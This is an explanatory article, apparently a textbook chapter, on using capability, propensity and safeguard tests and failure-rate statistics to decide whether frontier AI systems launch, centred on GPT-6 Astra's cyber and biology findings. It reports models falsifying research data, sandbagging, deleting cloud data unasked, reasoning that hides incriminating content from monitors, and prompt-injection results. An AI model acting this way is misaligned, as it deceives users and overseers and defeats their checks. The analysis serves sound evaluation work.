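# Using Test Evidence to Decide Whether an AI System Is Ready to Launch

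## What a launch decision is and what goes into it

A launch decision is the formal choice to release an AI system, release it with conditions, delay it or not release it. Developers of frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, prepare for this choice by testing what a system can do, how it behaves and how well its protections hold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) treats the decision as covering whether a system is released, in what form and under what conditions.

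Testers watch a system attempt a limited set of tasks under conditions they control. The people deciding whether to launch it must predict from those results what will happen when a great many strangers use it, some of them with bad intentions, for purposes nobody thought to test. Most of the difficulty in a launch decision comes from this prediction. It takes several steps of reasoning, and each step can go wrong.

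### What exactly gets released

A model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, that determine its output for any input. The developer sets the weights by training. Most people use a model through a product, which adds standing instructions, tools such as a web browser or a program that runs code, filters on inputs and outputs, user accounts and logs. The same model may run in a chat app, a coding assistant and a bank's help desk, and these products can differ a lot in how much damage they could do. For example, the coding assistant can run code, perhaps with all the permissions of the person who started it, while the help desk may have no way to do so.

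The claim that a model passed its tests is incomplete unless it specifies which tools, filters and permissions were in place. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of how human control over AI could fail, notes that developers may rely on a safeguard that nobody tested with the permissions and components of the deployed product.

Developers also choose who gets to use a system, and how. Ziosi and colleagues observe that companies often run their most advanced systems internally before anyone outside has access, and that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on this than about how they decide on public releases. Internal use is already a kind of launch, with its own risks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2023), the first safety framework from the company that makes the Claude models, counted misuse by insiders among the risks of deployment. It listed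 theft of the model and a model's escape during internal use separately, as "containment risks", which exist even if the company never sells anything.

The next stage is limited access, for chosen customers, vetted researchers or a small first wave of users. In a general release, anyone who signs up can use the model through an app or an API (an interface that lets other people's software send it requests). In both cases the model stays on computers the developer controls, so the developer can watch for abuse, tighten a filter, close an account or withdraw the model. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a model through the API (train it further on their own examples), which opens another route to misuse. Anthropic's 2023 policy required separate expert testing of each such route for its more dangerous class of models.

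Publishing the weights is different in kind, because anyone can then download the file, run it privately and change it. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that hosting sites can remove their copies, which hinders casual users, but nobody can recall all the copies already made. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, describe such releases as "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but can never undo that release. Filters and account checks run on the developer's servers, so they do not apply to downloaded copies. Those copies keep the refusals trained into the weights, but users can train them away, sometimes by accident while adapting the model for something harmless.

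There are still good reasons to publish weights. Outside researchers can inspect the model, hospitals and firms can run it without sending their data to anyone, and speakers of neglected languages can adapt it. Tse and colleagues list these benefits but still conclude that developers should set more cautious warning levels in pre-release tests of open-weight models. Some members of this group work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that has itself released open models. Open models can also be capable enough to worry about. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recounts that before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, its testers found the model only 1.2 percentage points behind the company's frontier closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge relevant to weapons.

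### The chain from threat to public account

As an example, an imaginary company called Fernhill has trained a model that is very good at programming and wants to sell it.

The work starts with a threat model, a description of who or what could cause a harm with the system, and by which steps. (AI developers often use the phrase for threats that come from a system, whereas in ordinary computer security it refers to threats against one.) Fernhill's staff worry about a criminal gang of ordinary skill that attacks small clinics with ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The gang must find staff addresses, send a convincing message, get its software running on one machine and then spread through the network to the patient files. Ziosi and colleagues describe a similar attack on small businesses and explain that AI help at each step could make attacks more frequent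 and more successful. Fernhill's experts think the gang can already do everything except spread through the network, so that is the step to test.

A test is a set of tasks that stands in for the step of concern. Fernhill's testers build a practice network, switch off the model's refusals, give it good tools and let it try to reach the files 50 times. Elicitation is their effort to draw out the most the model can do, and too little effort would make the model look safer than it is. The result is what they observe, in this case 18 successes in 50 attempts.

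Whether 18 is a lot depends on a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability, fixed in advance, at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Fernhill wrote down before training that a model would reach its threshold if it let people of ordinary skill take over a small organisation's network. It also wrote down a score, 10 out of 50, that would count as a sign that the model had reached the threshold. The threshold describes an ability in the world, and the score is only a proxy for it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a real document with nearly all of these steps in it, uses "proxies" in this sense. OpenAI accepts that a low score on some tests can help rule out a dangerous ability, while a high score does not prove one. It also treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a floor, since users may find ways to get more out of the model later. These two positions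 are slightly in tension, because if a score is a floor, a low one rules out less than a developer would like.

Fernhill treats the threshold as crossed because of the 18 successes, and turns to safeguards. These are technical or organisational measures that make a harm less likely or less severe. Fernhill trains the model to refuse such work, adds a filter that screens requests and answers, checks customers' identities and has staff review suspicious accounts. Then it hires a red team, people who try to make the system fail. The team plays the gang and gets the finished product to complete the break-in in 3 of 50 attempts.

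The residual risk, meaning the risk that remains, depends on how many gangs try, how long they keep trying, whether Fernhill's reviewers notice them and how much a locked clinic harms its patients, so it can't be stated as "6 per cent". OpenAI's framework likewise has the company weigh both the scale and the probability of harm at this point. Under the standard procedure, as Ziosi and colleagues describe it, a developer that finds the residual risk too high adds safeguards and assesses the risk again until it is acceptable or the developer gives up on the release.

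Fernhill's managers decide to offer the model through an API to customers whose identity they have checked. They attach release conditions, which are limits or duties that go with the launch. Staff must keep monitoring accounts, and the managers must reopen the decision if anyone finds a reliable way past the filter. They refuse to publish the weights. The test results are the same for both options, but the 3 in 50 came from a product with a filter and identity checks, which a downloaded file would not have, so the 18 is more relevant to an open release.

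The public account comes last. It is usually a system card, the document that reports a model's tests, safeguards and known limitations at release. Fernhill's card gives both numbers and adds that no defenders were watching the practice network. The card should rest on a written justification for the decision, which some developers expand into a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use). OpenAI commits to recording why it accepts the risk, along with foreseeable conditions under which that reasoning would no longer hold.

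A mistake early in this chain is hard to fix later. If Fernhill's staff had never thought of ransomware, they would not have built the practice network, and every later document could have been accurate but irrelevant. This is a weakness of current practice. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded AI companies' safety policies and gave most of them close to zero for commitments to look for risks the companies had not already identified.

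### Three kinds of test

Fernhill ran two kinds of test in that story and left out a third. Its first was a capability test, which checks whether the model can do something when a competent person pushes it to. The red team's exercise was a safeguard test, which checks what still gets through when the protections are on. The third, a propensity test, would show what the model tends to do when nobody is pushing it towards harm. Fernhill could give the model a routine maintenance job on the practice network, leave an administrator's password in a file, and see whether the model uses it without permission.

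*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda from an international group of AI scientists, explains why developers need both capability tests and propensity tests. Capability tests reveal whether a hazard exists, and propensity tests bear on how likely the model is to turn the capability into harm. How much each matters depends on the threat model. A ransomware gang already intends harm, so the model's good behaviour on ordinary jobs offers little reassurance against that threat. An agent working unattended inside a company's systems could cause harm without any criminal involved, so its propensity is the main thing to test.

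People often mistake one kind of result for another. Suppose the testers had left the refusals on and the model had declined all 50 break-ins. They would have learned only that it refuses direct requests, but a careless reader would conclude that it cannot break into networks. The reverse mistake is to treat the 18 successes as a forecast of 18 attacks.

Nearly all of these tests observe a system's behaviour from outside. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) allows for a parallel set of tests of a model's internal workings, but judges that researchers do not yet understand these well enough for a rigorous verdict on safety. A system can behave in endless ways, and testers see only a sample of them. The Singapore document gives the example of a system that would reliably explain how to build a bomb if asked in Morse code, which researchers discovered only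 after release. It concludes that current tests cannot rule out a given harmful capability or behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* similarly warns that the risk may still be high when red teams find nothing, particularly if they had little time or access.

### From model cards to legal duties

The public account is the oldest part of a launch decision. In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model come with a one- or two-page record of what it is for, what it is not for, how its makers measured it and how well it works for different groups of people. They presented the idea at a conference in January 2019, with a smile detector and a toxic-comment detector as worked examples. They were troubled that systematic errors, such as those of commercial face recognition on darker-skinned women, had come to light only once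 the systems were in use. A model card helps someone decide whether to use a model, but it does not oblige the maker to hold the model back.

Anthropic's policy of September 2023 introduced that obligation in voluntary form. It defined AI safety levels, loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous organisms, and paired each level of capability with measures for storing and deploying the model. Anthropic promised to pause scaling up its models, or delay deploying them, whenever it could not put the required measures in place in time. OpenAI followed in December with its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, under which it would score each model's risk before and after safeguards and could deploy only models that scored "medium" or below after them. OpenAI could therefore still deploy a very capable model if its safeguards were good enough, so the launch decision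 depends heavily on the tests of those safeguards.

In May 2024 sixteen companies signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, to go ahead only if they judged that the residual risk would stay below them and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model at all. The commitments were voluntary, and each company chose its own thresholds. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, compares the frameworks that twelve companies had published by December 2025. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, but only seven included an intention to draw out a model's full abilities when testing. Magic and xAI set capability thresholds without including that intention, and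 testing that doesn't draw out a model's full abilities can make it appear to be below a threshold when it isn't.

The frameworks then became a foundation for law in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of Anthropic's later policy by the research institute GovAI. Companies keep revising their frameworks. Anthropic had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, and much of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers risk reports, which are periodic written assessments of the danger from the company's models and of the safeguards on them.

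The thresholds have stayed vaguer than the Seoul text intended. Its signatories agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. But *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored every company it assessed below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and found that many thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition.

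## Deciding whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability

A developer whose threshold rests on a word like "severe" still has to decide whether a particular model has reached it. It can conclude that the model meets the threshold, that it doesn't, or that nobody can rule it out yet. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published with the model on 3 September 2026, has an example of each. OpenAI rates models in three areas, each with a High level and a Critical level above it. It rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity, the first model it had placed at that level. In biology and chemistry, it treated Astra as High without having shown that it was, and judged that it was not Critical. In AI self-improvement, roughly the ability to do AI research, it put Astra below High, even though the model scored 78 per cent on a test built from bugs that had taken OpenAI's researchers hours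 or days to fix.

All of these findings concern one model. They differ in certainty because some tests support much stronger inferences than others.

### What a score can rule out and what it can prove

OpenAI's High threshold for biology is that a model could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. Nobody can test this directly, since that would mean helping untrained people to make a weapon. OpenAI hypothesizes that a novice's main obstacle is practical laboratory skill, such as working out why an experiment failed, so it tests the model on questions about that. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI takes as a warning sign. For three of the four tests, the threshold is roughly the 80th-percentile expert score. For the other, it is the score from giving the experts' most common answer to each question.

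| Test of laboratory troubleshooting | Warning score | Astra | Astra, counting refusals as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology questions, some with images | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Published procedures with errors added | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Unpublished procedures with errors added | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra passed the warning score on three tests out of four, and OpenAI concluded that it should treat the model as High. On the multiple-choice test, Astra passed the warning score only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers. OpenAI does this because Astra might well have known the answers it declined to give, and a user who got past the refusals would then have them. The adjusted score is an upper bound on what the model knew in that test. OpenAI can still view test results as a floor on the model's overall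 capability, because testers who pushed harder might have drawn out more.

None of this proves that Astra could help a novice make a weapon. A model can beat most virologists at a quiz and still be poor at coaching a beginner through months of laboratory work, and there may be other obstacles that the quiz doesn't test. A high score shows only that one obstacle may be gone. A low score can be more informative, because if the tested ability is necessary, a model that lacks it can't provide the help a novice would need.

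OpenAI used this reasoning to conclude that it did not need to treat Astra as Critical in biology. A model reaches that level if it can help an expert develop a new and highly dangerous threat, or carry out the whole engineering process without a person. OpenAI chose four prediction tasks about proteins and viruses as proxies for skill in biological design, and Astra fell short on all four. On one of them, predicting how small changes affect a protein's function, it scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, below the warning score of 0.60.

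That conclusion depends on several assumptions. The tasks must test something an expert would really need, although one of them concerns viruses that infect only bacteria. The testers must have drawn out the model's best performance, and the model must not have been underperforming on purpose (sandbagging). OpenAI used a version of Astra trained not to refuse, which removes one obvious reason for a falsely low score. The warning scores must also be set correctly. OpenAI writes that setting one is "difficult" for three of the four tasks, and that it relied on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. On all but one task, Astra scored so far below the warning score that a modest error in setting it would not have changed the finding. On the remaining task, Astra scored 0.528 against a warning score of 0.600.

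Tests can also have defects that the score alone would not reveal. In an older biology test, the model had to pick out the working candidates from a group of five without being told how many worked. OpenAI read transcripts of the model's attempts and found that some earlier versions had inferred the number from a setting in the test software whose name included "single_true". OpenAI retired the test partly because of this flaw.

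### How OpenAI found that Astra was Critical for cybersecurity

In cybersecurity, testers can test a dangerous capability much more directly. They can put real software on an isolated machine, ask a model to break into it and see whether the break-in works.

A few terms are necessary here. An exploit is a program or input that uses a flaw in software to do something its owner has not allowed. A zero-day is a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about, so no fix exists. A hardened system is one whose owners have added and switched on strong defences. Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical if it meets either of two criteria:

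- It can find zero-days "of all severity levels" and build working exploits for them, in many hardened real-world critical systems, without human intervention.
- It can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, when someone gives it only a broad goal.

OpenAI concluded on the night of 6 August that it could not rule out a Critical level of capability in Astra, and announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet its new security requirements and continued testing. It published its firm finding on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026).

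The most striking result in the evidence was Astra's score of 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which it achieved even at the lowest reasoning effort that OpenAI tested. This public benchmark uses 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. For each flaw, the model gets a short description, the source code and the fix, and tries to build an exploit. It earns partial credit for reaching intermediate stages, and full credit if it runs its own code on the target in at least one of five attempts.

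OpenAI was right not to base its finding on this score. The flaws were old and public, so Astra's training data may have included them and other people's exploits for them, a problem researchers call contamination. In one clear case that OpenAI found, Astra failed to build a working exploit for the flaw it was given. It then recalled a different, later flaw, attacked the software through that one and got full credit. Astra did break in, but its success was little evidence of whether it could work out an attack on something unfamiliar.

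Even a perfect score without contamination would have been incomplete evidence. ExploitBench gives the model a flaw that someone else has found, whereas the first Critical criterion is about finding new ones. A score of 100 per cent also doesn't show how much more the model could do.

So OpenAI built a replacement set of 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. OpenAI reports that Astra managed to run its own code much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, while producing far less text. Astra also found two zero-days and used them in its attacks, although the test didn't require this. Those two discoveries are arguably better evidence for the first criterion than the score. However, 20 flaws is a small sample, and all of them came from one piece of software. The set will also become less useful, because later models may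 train on public discussion of the flaws.

The strongest evidence came from tests supervised by OpenAI's own security experts. They gave Astra a widely used browser and the core of an operating system, with source code and ordinary research tools, and asked it to find unknown flaws and break in. The experts could step in for safety and check results, but they could not offer ideas or steer the work. Astra had up to 64 subagents (helpers working under the main agent). It produced a working attack on the browser after 29 hours. The experts then noticed that their copy lacked some of the defences in the public version, so they asked Astra to adapt the attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. Astra broke into the operating system within 12 hours. OpenAI withheld the product names and reported the flaws to the software's maintainers.

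Without the detail about the missing defences, a reader might have thought the first success was against a fully hardened browser. OpenAI caught the mistake and repeated the test, so the second result is the one to use.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that OpenAI worked with on the evaluation, gives a more mixed picture. Its main test uses real, current software and devices with no planted flaws. Astra achieved 86 of the test's 226 goals, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several zero-days. But neither model completed any of the challenges in the hardest group, and Irregular concluded that Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". This casts some doubt on a finding whose two criteria both mention hardened targets.

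The two sets of results may still be compatible. OpenAI's experts let Astra work on the browser for 41 hours in total with a great deal of parallel help, which could explain successes that Irregular didn't see. The testers may also have meant different things by "hardened", which has no agreed definition. Difficulty labels are also imprecise, because a challenge that looks hard to testers is not always hard for the model. Astra succeeded on 63 per cent of the challenges that Irregular labelled Easy, 30 per cent of the Medium ones and 39 per cent of the Hard ones.

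The first criterion, read strictly, requires "many" hardened critical systems, and OpenAI's expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI had to judge whether that was enough, and it chose the more cautious answer. If that judgement was wrong, it caused customers some unnecessary friction and delayed OpenAI's own product. The opposite mistake would have put a model with these abilities on sale with weaker protections.

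### The UK AI Security Institute's later test

Three months after the release, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published more evidence. AISI builds cyber ranges, which are practice networks for simulated attacks. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an AISI range that imitated a small, weakly defended company. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports on AISI's hardest range so far, which has much stronger defences and no deliberately planted way in.

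Zero Energy imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections in its network. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the models started with a connection to the network but no login details. AISI told them to take administrative control of the research section and gave no further guidance. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. AISI said GPT-6 Astra succeeded in "every completed run", which meant 11 runs because an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026). *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, a later version of the model, succeeded in all 12 of its runs.

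The result bears mainly on OpenAI's second criterion, since the models had a broad goal, a defended target and no help. Zorz notes that AISI spends a lot of its technical report on caveats, and several of them affect how far the result goes:

- AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, so this was purely a capability test.
- The network had automatic protection on its machines, but no security team and no person or AI responding to alarms.
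- AISI had turned off one group of Windows defences because they worked badly on simulated machines, and the software lacked fixes from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, with no cloud services, no real users and none of the forgotten old equipment that real companies accumulate.
- A mistake in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines.

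The router mistake let the models skip the opening stage, which weakens any claim that they carried out a whole attack. But it can't explain the whole result, because GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the same range and made no progress. The lack of defenders is harder to adjust for. AISI had already cautioned that its ranges had no active defenders and no penalties for setting off alarms. An intruder that spends many hours trying things in a real company may well be noticed, and Zero Energy doesn't measure how often that would happen.

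Other conditions could have made the models look weaker than they are. AISI says better supporting software, a larger budget or a person steering the work might improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which matters most for a threat model involving criminals.

Shanklin (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* that AISI had expected its test, Zero Energy, to hold "for a lot longer". A test is saturated when models do so well that it no longer separates stronger models from weaker ones. The first two models to solve Zero Energy saturated its success rate, but they still differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Cost also matters to a risk assessment because it affects who can afford to try and how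 often.

OpenAI has the same problem with its own tests. By the time it assessed Astra, it had retired both of the automated tests it had used to decide whether a model was High for cybersecurity, because models had saturated them. It added a new test of taking apart unfamiliar programs, built from privately written software to avoid contamination, but this didn't keep the test from being too easy. In the first OpenAI system card to include the test, Astra solved 99.2 per cent of it within four attempts.

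### Findings made as a precaution

The Astra finding was unusual because it was based on demonstrations of something close to the danger. Two well-known findings from 2025 were made without such demonstrations.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, the level it reserves for models that could substantially help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that compares AI companies' safety practices, counted more than ten reported tests in this area, including a trial of how much the model helped people, red-teaming by outside experts and several sets of biology questions. Anthropic had still not determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, but it applied the stronger protections because it could no longer clearly rule that out.

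OpenAI did much the same two months later with ChatGPT agent, a model that could browse the web and run code for its user. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* states that OpenAI did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI treated the model as High anyway and switched on the matching safeguards.

Both companies had in effect reversed the burden of proof. Under their precautionary reading of a threshold, stronger protections apply unless somebody shows that a model isn't dangerous, whereas ordinarily they wait until somebody shows that it is. This makes sense when proof would be slow or unethical to obtain and the possible harm is very large. It also reduces the temptation to test lightly, since a developer that wants to avoid the safeguards needs good evidence that the model is below the threshold.

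Precautionary safeguards get in the way of legitimate biologists, and a precautionary finding can stay unresolved for a long time. OpenAI's biology finding for Astra, nearly fourteen months after ChatGPT agent, was still precautionary, and OpenAI said further laboratory studies might change it. Both models were rated "High," so the rating alone doesn't show whether the danger grew in between. In cybersecurity, by contrast, OpenAI went from "cannot rule out" to a firm finding in less than a month, because testers can check directly whether an exploit runs.

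Precaution also depends on developers testing for dangerous capabilities. In its mid-2025 comparison, the Future of Life Institute found no reported tests of dangerous biological or chemical ability for DeepSeek's R1, xAI's Grok 3 or Zhipu AI's GLM-4. Meta said that it had tested Llama 4 but gave no results. Because the developers had published no findings either way, it would be a mistake to assume that these models fell below a threshold.

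### Vague thresholds and the case for judgement

These cases depended heavily on the meaning of words such as "hardened", "many" and "meaningful". Critics think that developers have left themselves too much room for interpretation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, by researchers at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, gives the fullest version of this criticism. It scores the published frameworks of twelve companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in older industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, so impossible standards don't fully explain the low scores.

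The weakest area was thresholds, where even that imaginary best company would have scored only 39 per cent. The researchers want each company to state the most risk it will accept, based on how likely a harm is and how bad it would be. For cyberattacks, the harm might be measured in economic damage. The company would then choose a measurable sign of danger and pair it with a measurable standard for its safeguards. A model that showed the sign could not go ahead until the safeguards met the standard. Without such pairs, outsiders find it hard to predict what a company will do, or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

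When a company drops a capability threshold just after its model has passed it, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the company improved its method or lowered its standards. This happened with xAI's framework, which contained specific capability thresholds in draft. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which scored above the draft's thresholds on tests of cyber ability, and in August it published the final framework without the thresholds. SaferAI's researchers report this sequence without establishing a motive, and xAI may have had a legitimate reason.

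SaferAI acknowledges several limits to its study. The researchers read only the frameworks, so a careful company could score below a careless one with a more detailed document. They gave credit for having a threshold, whether or not it was set at a sensible level, so a company could score well with one far too high to catch anything. The scoring involved judgement, although several researchers checked it and they published their reasons. SaferAI had also helped G42, which came third, write its framework.

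Developers have a serious argument for keeping some discretion. OpenAI describes its framework as a guide for spotting progress in capabilities and planning how to respond, and notes that it wrote the first version well before models were capable of anything like this. If it had tied Critical in 2023 to a score on a particular hacking test, models might have saturated that test long before they could break into a hardened browser, or picked up the answers in training. OpenAI would then have had to follow a threshold it no longer trusted or change it under commercial pressure. With Astra, human judgement led OpenAI to discount a perfect score and look for better evidence. SaferAI's researchers accept that discretion may be pragmatic while the science is so uncertain.

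This is a good argument against tying a threshold permanently to one benchmark, but the threshold's wording must still be possible to check. A threshold can be qualitative and still be fairly precise. According to the SaferAI study, one outcome that Meta's framework aims to prevent is an attack, automated from start to finish, on a company-sized network that follows best practice, with all its software up to date and more than a password needed to log in. That description contains no score, but a reader can still compare AISI's Zero Energy test with it phrase by phrase. The test falls short because the network was small, its software was missing recent fixes, and the router mistake let the models skip the first stage of the attack.

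## What a measured failure rate can and cannot show

GPT-6 Astra broke into AISI's hardest practice network in all 11 of its completed runs. Its true success rate could still be as low as 76 per cent, since a model with that rate would succeed in all 11 runs about one time in twenty. This uncertainty hardly matters for a finding about dangerous capability, because a model that gets in three times out of four is dangerous enough. Claims of safety are harder to support because they often require failures to be so rare that testers never see one, and a few hundred tests without a failure are weak evidence that failures are that rare.

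### When testers see no failures

Suppose a model fails on a proportion p of uses, and testers run n independent trials. Each trial has a chance of 1 − p of being clean, so the chance that all of them are clean is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a completely clean test would take a lot of luck. By convention, statisticians reject any value of p that would produce one less than 5 per cent of the time. The largest value they can't reject is the 95 per cent upper limit:

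(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three.

| Clean trials | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures a day at that limit, with a million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 0.99% | 9,900 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
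| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

A run of 300 clean trials still allows a failure rate of nearly 1 per cent. A shop might accept that rate from an agent that issues small refunds, but few people would accept it from a model that might help someone make a weapon. To claim a rate below one in a million, a developer needs about 3 million clean trials. If one trial fails, the upper limit on the rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, and the developer needs about 4.7 million trials in total. Even with a true rate of one in a million, there is a 63 per cent chance of at least one failure on any day with a million uses.

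The 95 per cent describes how reliable the method is, not the chance that the failure rate is below the limit. That chance also depends on what the testers knew beforehand. If the previous version failed often, they have reason to be less confident that the rate is below the limit.

The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. OpenAI reports that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, gave Astra a simulated research task and checked whether it falsified data. In 20,000 runs whose instructions explained the harm false data would do, Astra never falsified data, which puts the upper limit on its failure rate at about one in 6,700. In 10,000 runs without the explanation, it falsified data 17 times, a rate more than ten times that limit. The same caution applies to OpenAI's honeypot test, in which Astra never attacked the decoys testers had planted.

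### Intervals and related test items

Most tests produce some failures. At Fernhill, the imaginary company, the red team completed a break-in in 3 of 50 attempts, a measured rate of 6 per cent. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit such a result reasonably well. For 3 in 50, the 95 per cent interval runs from 1.3 to 16.5 per cent. If the true rate were 16.5 per cent, the red team would succeed 3 times or fewer in only 2.5 per cent of such tests. If the true rate were 1.3 per cent, it would succeed 3 times or more in only 2.5 per cent of them.

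A common shortcut is to take the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which here gives −0.6 to 12.6 per cent. A negative rate is impossible and the upper limit is too low, so the shortcut is a poor choice for rare failures.

All of this assumes the trials are independent. Suppose 300 clean trials consist of 30 scenarios that testers ran 10 times each. If the runs within a scenario always turn out the same way, the testers have only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is 9.5 per cent instead of 1 per cent. If the runs are only partly correlated, statisticians estimate the effective number of trials by dividing the actual number by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of runs per scenario and r is the correlation between them. With 10 runs per scenario and a correlation of 0.3, 300 trials provide about as much evidence as 81 independent ones.

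One example is a large public competition on indirect prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material an AI agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attack, ran the competition, and *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reported the results. The 464 participants had to make an agent do something harmful without its final message to the user revealing the attack. When the agents were using software tools, 4.82 per cent of attempts succeeded (95 per cent interval 4.68 to 4.96).

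An interval that narrow corresponds to about 90,000 independent attempts, but these attempts were not independent. The organisers removed exact duplicates but kept near-copies. One participant contributed 63 almost identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. A different group of attackers could easily have produced a rate outside the interval.

### When a difference between two models is real

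Suppose Fernhill improves its filter and the red team now succeeds once in 50 attempts, down from three. If the new filter were no better than the old one, a difference at least this large would occur 62 per cent of the time. Fernhill would need roughly 750 attempts on each version to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real fall in the success rate from 6 to 3 per cent.

OpenAI had far more data when it compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol. It had each model continue from the same point in 54,218 tasks that its own staff had given to its coding agent, Codex. An automated monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting cloud data without asking, 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. If the models were equally prone to it, each of the 107 flags would be equally likely to belong to either one. A split this uneven would then occur less than one time in a thousand, so chance is a poor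 explanation.

The size of the improvement is less certain. OpenAI reports 53 per cent fewer flags, but the counts are compatible with a reduction of about 30 to 69 per cent. The calculation also can't show whether the monitor was equally good at catching both models. The monitor judged them by their written reasoning, and OpenAI found in separate tests that Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information.

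A difference that is "not statistically significant" may still be real. OpenAI uses this phrase for Astra's worse result on handling hateful requests that include images. It means that the test could not distinguish a real decline from chance, and the interval would show how large the decline might be. It is also common to mistake chance for a real difference. In a hundred comparisons between two identical models, about five would look significant at the usual 5 per cent level.

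### Attackers who can try again

An attacker who fails can usually make another attempt. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance that all k of them fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

An attack that works 1 per cent of the time has a 14 per cent chance of working at least once in 15 attempts, and a 63 per cent chance in 100. With a 6 per cent success rate per attempt, the gang in Fernhill's threat model would have a 60 per cent chance of getting through at least once in 15 attempts.

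Astra's system card includes a result of this kind. Gray Swan tested a version of the model with its safeguards on, using 1,810 attacks selected from two rounds of its competition in early 2026. OpenAI reports an estimated 8.5 per cent chance that at least one of 15 attempts on a scenario would succeed against Astra, compared with 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol.

It is tempting to work backwards from these figures to a rate per attempt. Setting 1 − (1 − p)^15 equal to 0.085 gives 0.59 per cent for Astra, and the same calculation gives 2.1 per cent for Sol. This would be correct if every scenario were equally hard to attack. But 8.5 per cent is an average over unlike scenarios, and very different mixtures of scenarios would produce it:

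| Possible mixture of scenarios | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 150 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every scenario has a 0.59% chance per attempt | 0.6% | 8.5% | 59% |
| A tenth have a 12% chance, the rest none | 1.2% | 8.5% | 10% |
| 8.5% always fail, the rest never | 8.5% | 8.5% | 8.5% |

If the first row were true, a patient attacker would eventually succeed in almost any scenario, and the developer should limit repeated attempts. If the last row were true, extra attempts wouldn't help the attacker, and the developer should concentrate on the few weak scenarios. OpenAI also plots the rates for 1 and 10 attempts. Those rates would rule out some mixtures, but many others could still produce all three rates.

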